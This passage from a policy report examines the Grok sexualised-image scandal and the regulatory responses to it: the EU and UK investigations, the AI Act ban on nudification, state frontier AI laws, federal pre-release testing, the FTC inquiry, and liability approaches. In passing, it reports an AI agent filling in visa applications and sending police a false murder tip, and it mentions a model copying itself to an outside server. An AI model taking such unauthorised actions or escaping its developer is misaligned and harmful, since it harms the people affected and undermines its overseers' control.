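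CCDH's total is higher partly because it included men and children and counted anyone in underwear or swimwear, even in an ordinary beach photo. Neither method could tell whether the person pictured had agreed to the image, so nobody knows how many of the images were abusive. The estimate for children is also based on only 101 pictures. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 19,000 to 28,000, and judging someone's age from an altered image adds more uncertainty. Some later accounts give the figure as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which is a stronger claim than the sample supports.

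A third study, by the research group AI Forensics, drew on 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the week ending 1 January. It found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire" and that 81% of those people appeared to be women, Computer Weekly reported. The three studies used different samples and definitions, but all found that sexualised images made up a large share of Grok's output, so a tester with a few dozen photographs could probably have found the problem in an afternoon.

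### What xAI changed and what it said

X first put the responsibility on its users. Its Safety account said at the start of January that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). Punishing users may deter some of them, but it does not help the person in a picture Grok has already published. PBS's *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* reports that journalists who asked about the images got the reply "legacy media lies".

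On 8 January, X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January, X said the Grok account would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user. xAI also promised to block content in places where it was illegal.

These measures had gaps. Conger and colleagues found that Grok now mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still produced leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits didn't apply to Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children in CCDH's sample were still public on X, according to Holyrood. Reuters found that Grok was still making sexualised pictures even when users said the subjects had not consented (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*,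 2026).

X introduced its main restriction 16 days after the launch. It could presumably have done so beforehand, since the restriction doesn't seem to have needed a new model.

The Washington Post's *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users* reports that safety teams at X repeatedly warned management that its AI tools could let users make sexual images of children or celebrities. The Post relied on documents and interviews with more than half a dozen former employees, some of them anonymous. heise online's *Media report*, which summarises the Post's findings, adds that xAI's own safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other competitors had several dozen.

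If the Post's account is right, xAI and X had better warning than OpenAI did before the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, because X's safety staff had named the harm, the likely victims and the legal risk. The Post didn't report who decided to launch anyway.

### The European Commission's case

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess "systemic" risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to children. They must do this at least once a year and before deploying any function likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks.

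The European Commission opened its case on 26 January, saying in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026) that the risks "seem to have materialised". It is examining whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, and whether X sent the Commission a special risk report on Grok's functions before deploying them.

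The second point should be fairly easy to settle, because it depends only on whether X sent a report beforehand. If it did, the dispute would be about the report's quality. A company could write a risk assessment on time, call the danger low and launch the next day, and the Commission would then have to show that the analysis was inadequate.

X's published reports suggest that this is a realistic possibility. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) found that none of X's three annual risk reports assessed Grok. One report called child sexual abuse material a "highly adversarial area" but still classed its spread as a "low risk item". The reports also dealt with protecting minors mostly by checking ages and controlling which minors could use the platform. That approach would not protect a child who has never used X but whose photograph someone else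 uploads.

Vergnolle argues that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X or a related system that X should have assessed, not a separate service from another company, as X might claim. Her argument seems right for an account that publishes pictures on X itself. X may have written a separate report for Grok even though its annual reports don't mention one. Only the company and the Commission know whether it did.

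The case was still open on 3 December 2026, and the Commission had announced no finding. It had ordered X to keep documents about Grok until the end of the year, according to Creatives Unite's *The Commission Opens Official Probe Into X Over AI Chatbot's Role*.

A case against Meta suggests how long this may take. The European Commission opened it in April 2024 and reached a preliminary view more than two and a half years later, on 3 December 2026. It said in *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) that Meta had not properly assessed the severity and probability of scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. Microsoft's published impact assessment form has no column for either, so a platform that copied the form could face the same objection. If the Commission confirms its view, it can fine Meta up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover, and the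 same limit applies to X.

### Ofcom's case

The UK regulator, Ofcom, moved faster at first. It contacted X on 5 January, gave it until 9 January to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to assess the risk that people will see illegal content, and to update that assessment before making significant changes to the service (Ofcom, 2026). Platforms must also take proportionate steps to prevent such content and remove it quickly.

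On 3 February Ofcom decided that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this investigation, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks regulation. The Act mainly covers services where users share content with each other, along with search engines and pornography sites, so Ofcom could investigate what Grok published on X but not the company that had trained the model. X's first restrictions did not apply to Grok's own app and website, which were also harder for Ofcom to regulate.

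In February and March, Ofcom's researchers tested X and Grok using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. These tests are better evidence than a company's description of its filters because they show what an ordinary user would get.

On 14 October, Ofcom narrowed the case. It had found that some accounts without age checks could reach pornography on X, a fault not directly related to the Grok reports. X fixed the fault, and Ofcom stopped pursuing the duties specific to children without making any finding on them. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) shows that the duty to assess illegal content is still part of the case. That duty covers sexual images of children, so the investigation still includes the worst of what Grok produced.

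Ofcom had not issued a provisional decision by then and planned another update before the end of the year. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its qualifying worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. In the most serious cases it can ask a court to make internet providers block a site.

Other authorities had acted sooner. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok in January, and California opened an inquiry. French authorities searched X's Paris offices on 3 February, while the US federal government largely did not intervene, according to *The Trump Administration’s Grok Dilemma* (Branch, 2026).

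Neither the EU nor the UK law requires a regulator to approve a risk assessment before launch, so the duty to assess risk works only if companies expect a penalty for ignoring it. Grok made most of the images in under two weeks, and the two main investigations had produced no penalty after ten months. A manager deciding whether to delay a popular feature might reasonably conclude that any penalty would come much later.

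### The ban on "nudification"

The EU has since added a simpler rule to its AI Act. From 2 December 2026, the Act bans AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, and victims can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

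Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another law when it hadn't finished enforcing the one it had. That's a fair complaint, but a ban has the advantage that the Commission can look at what the system produces, whereas under the DSA it has to examine a company's reasoning about risk. The difficult cases will be general image editors, which have many harmless uses but can also undress someone in a photo if the filters fail. The Commission's guidelines on how the ban applies are still in draft and open for comment until 8 January 2027.

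### What the frontier AI laws make compulsory

The laws written for frontier AI would have done little about Grok's images. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, addresses "catastrophic" risk, which it defines as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping with mass-casualty weapons, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Millions of humiliating images don't meet that definition. SB 53 makes developers assess dangerous capabilities, whereas the DSA and the Online Safety Act make platforms assess a product's effects on people.

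The EU comes closest to covering both. Its AI Act has binding rules for developers of general-purpose models, and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them one way to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety, and Meta refused to sign.

Under the safety chapter, the developer of a very powerful model writes a safety framework and says who in the company is responsible for what. Before putting a model on the market, the developer gives the EU's AI Office a model report, which describes the model, the tests, the safeguards and why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The developer must look at four named risks and search for others, including risks to fundamental rights. An assessor could well argue that mass production of sexual images is a risk to fundamental rights.

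Another chapter covers documentation for companies that build products on someone else's model. These companies must receive enough information to understand what the model can do and where it fails, and signatories promise to answer requests for more, normally within 14 days. This could help a company like Microsoft, which sells Copilot using models from OpenAI and Anthropic. It would do less for a town council that buys Copilot, because the council uses the finished product rather than building on the model.

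In California, a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. With each new frontier model, it must publish a report that covers the intended uses, any restrictions, a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment and the role of any outside evaluators. It must also assess the catastrophic risk from using its models internally and send summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The law protects employees who report serious dangers.

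New York's RAISE Act is similar but has a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. The state has already opened registration for the companies the law covers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The table compares these two state laws with the EU's rules.

| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of general-purpose models; the safety chapter covers the most powerful, normally those trained with over 10²⁵ operations | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Large frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue |
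| What they must assess | Weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation and other systemic risks | Catastrophic risk, including from internal use | Catastrophic risk, broadly as in California |
| What they publish | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to reduce risk; the AI Office gets the full versions | The framework, and a report with each new model | The safety framework |
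| Deadline for reporting incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Outside evaluation of the model, with exceptions | None required | None required |
| Maximum penalty | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
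| Start | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, follows the same general approach and also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. Since the biggest developers operate in every state, this law alone may be enough to make them all hire auditors. The effect of the audits will depend largely on whether they cover adequacy as well as compliance.

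A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue could face a $600 million fine in the EU, but at most $1 million for a single violation in California, or about 26 minutes of revenue. For a company that size, bad publicity and the risk of a lawsuit probably matter more than California's fine.

The most important change in SB 53 is that a developer can now break the law by breaking its own published policy. Before 2026, if OpenAI or Anthropic ignored its safety framework, outsiders could do little more than criticize it. But the company still writes the framework and can change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A cautious lawyer might advise replacing "we will pause" with "we will consider appropriate measures", because the second promise is nearly impossible to break.

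None of the three regimes in the table requires a developer to give a particular employee the power to stop a release. A developer must describe its internal governance, but it can comply by truthfully stating that the chief executive makes every decision.

### Putting SB 53 into practice

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study published in November, examines how California should apply SB 53. It describes lawmakers as facing an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may allow serious harm to happen first. SB 53 leaves developers to design their own risk management, requires them to disclose evidence about it, and lets the government check what they say.

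Several choices are still open, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials should sort incident reports. The sorting method could easily determine whether the law is useful. Suppose the state receives 300 reports in a year, most of them about minor faults. If two officials read them in order of arrival, a report of a model copying itself to an outside server could wait for weeks.

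The Carnegie study calls SB 53 a critical first step. It recommends that California increase the number of people who can evaluate models, ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The first is probably the most urgent, since the state can't verify much without skilled staff or contractors.

Many of the contributors have inside knowledge of the law, so the study is well informed but not entirely detached. One writer has since joined Anthropic, another now works for the Californian office that receives the incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

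### Federal access before release

The US has no federal law like SB 53. In June 2026, an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which the government would get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement.

In practice, companies may not feel free to refuse. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models that month, and OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare analysis calls the result a licensing system in all but name. Kahn (2026) similarly writes in *Strict liability is gaining traction* that the administration described its measures as voluntary but strongly implied that companies that didn't cooperate would face restrictions on their products.

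Thirty days of government testing could be valuable, because the testers have no stake in the launch and some of them know classified details about weapons and cyberattacks. But outsiders can't tell what the government tests for, what counts as a pass or who decides. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026). Because the tests are secret, a company that fails can't easily challenge the result, and customers learn nothing from a pass.

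The White House went further in October, after Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent police a false tip about a murder. Anthropic had told the governments involved only months after the events. The White House ordered frontier developers to disclose any such incidents immediately and help repair the damage, which Kahn calls the closest the administration had come to a mandate. The order also covers incidents that state law might miss, since a false tip that police marked as spam falls far short of California's definition of a catastrophe.

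### The FTC inquiry

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against AI companies without a new law because it already has the power to stop unfair or deceptive business practices. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an inquiry that began in the summer. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026).

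Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and it said people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and changes to how it designs its models. The FTC has not accused either company of breaking the law.

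The inquiry could make customer documents much more important, because the FTC could compare them with internal emails and logs that customers never see. If a developer claimed in a system card that it monitored every conversation for misuse, but its records showed that monitoring was off for months, the FTC might call the claim deceptive. Companies might respond by publishing less, since a vague card is harder to prove false than a precise one. Careless enforcement could therefore punish the developers that disclose most.

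### Disclosure, licences, audits and liability

People who want to make developers more accountable mostly favour one or more of four approaches: compulsory disclosure, licensing, outside audits and strict liability.

SB 53 relies on disclosure, which costs relatively little, doesn't require officials to know in advance what a good safety test looks like, and gives them evidence for better rules later. But it leaves the decision to launch entirely with the company. xAI could have accurately reported that Grok would undress people in images on request, and launched the feature the same day. Publication helps only if customers, journalists or regulators can act on the information in time.

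Licensing is the only one of the four designed to stop a dangerous release before it happens, because the developer would have to wait for permission. But the licensing body needs to be competent and fair. Officials might take months over a harmless model, approve a bad one because they don't understand it, or favour companies with friends in government. The secrecy of the federal framework makes these worries more convincing. A licence for a model also might not have prevented the Grok problem, which arose when X added a function to a product that was already on sale. Regulators would have to license important changes as well, and large platforms make changes every day.

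Outside auditors can examine evidence that a company won't publish, and their pay doesn't depend on launching on time. Audits are therefore a sensible addition to disclosure, which otherwise relies on companies to describe themselves honestly. But qualified auditors are scarce, and the developer normally pays them. An annual audit also comes too late to prevent the harm from a feature that does most of its damage in 11 days, unless the auditors had already noticed that nobody was assessing new features.

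Under strict liability, a company must pay for the harm it causes even if it wasn't careless and had no bad intent. Kahn compares this to laws in many places that make a tiger's owner responsible for anyone it hurts, whatever precautions the owner took. A victim of a fake picture wouldn't have to prove which test xAI should have run, or obtain its internal emails, and the company would have a financial reason to find the problem first. Courts or lawmakers would still have to decide how much of the blame belongs to the user who typed the request, since X tried to put all of it on users.

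Kahn also warns that strict liability might not work. The threat of liability is weakest for the largest disasters. A developer worth $50 billion can't pay for $500 billion of damage, so it has no financial reason to prevent damage beyond the first $50 billion. Compulsory insurance would help if insurers could price the risk, but they have almost no past catastrophes to base their prices on.

The rule could also discourage companies from releasing open-weight models, because the developer would be liable for copies that it can't monitor or withdraw. Kahn also worries that AI companies might move into their customers' businesses. A developer that has to pay for every mistake in a hospital's or law firm's product may prefer to build that product itself, so that it controls the filters and permissions. That could make some products safer, but it would leave customers with fewer suppliers.
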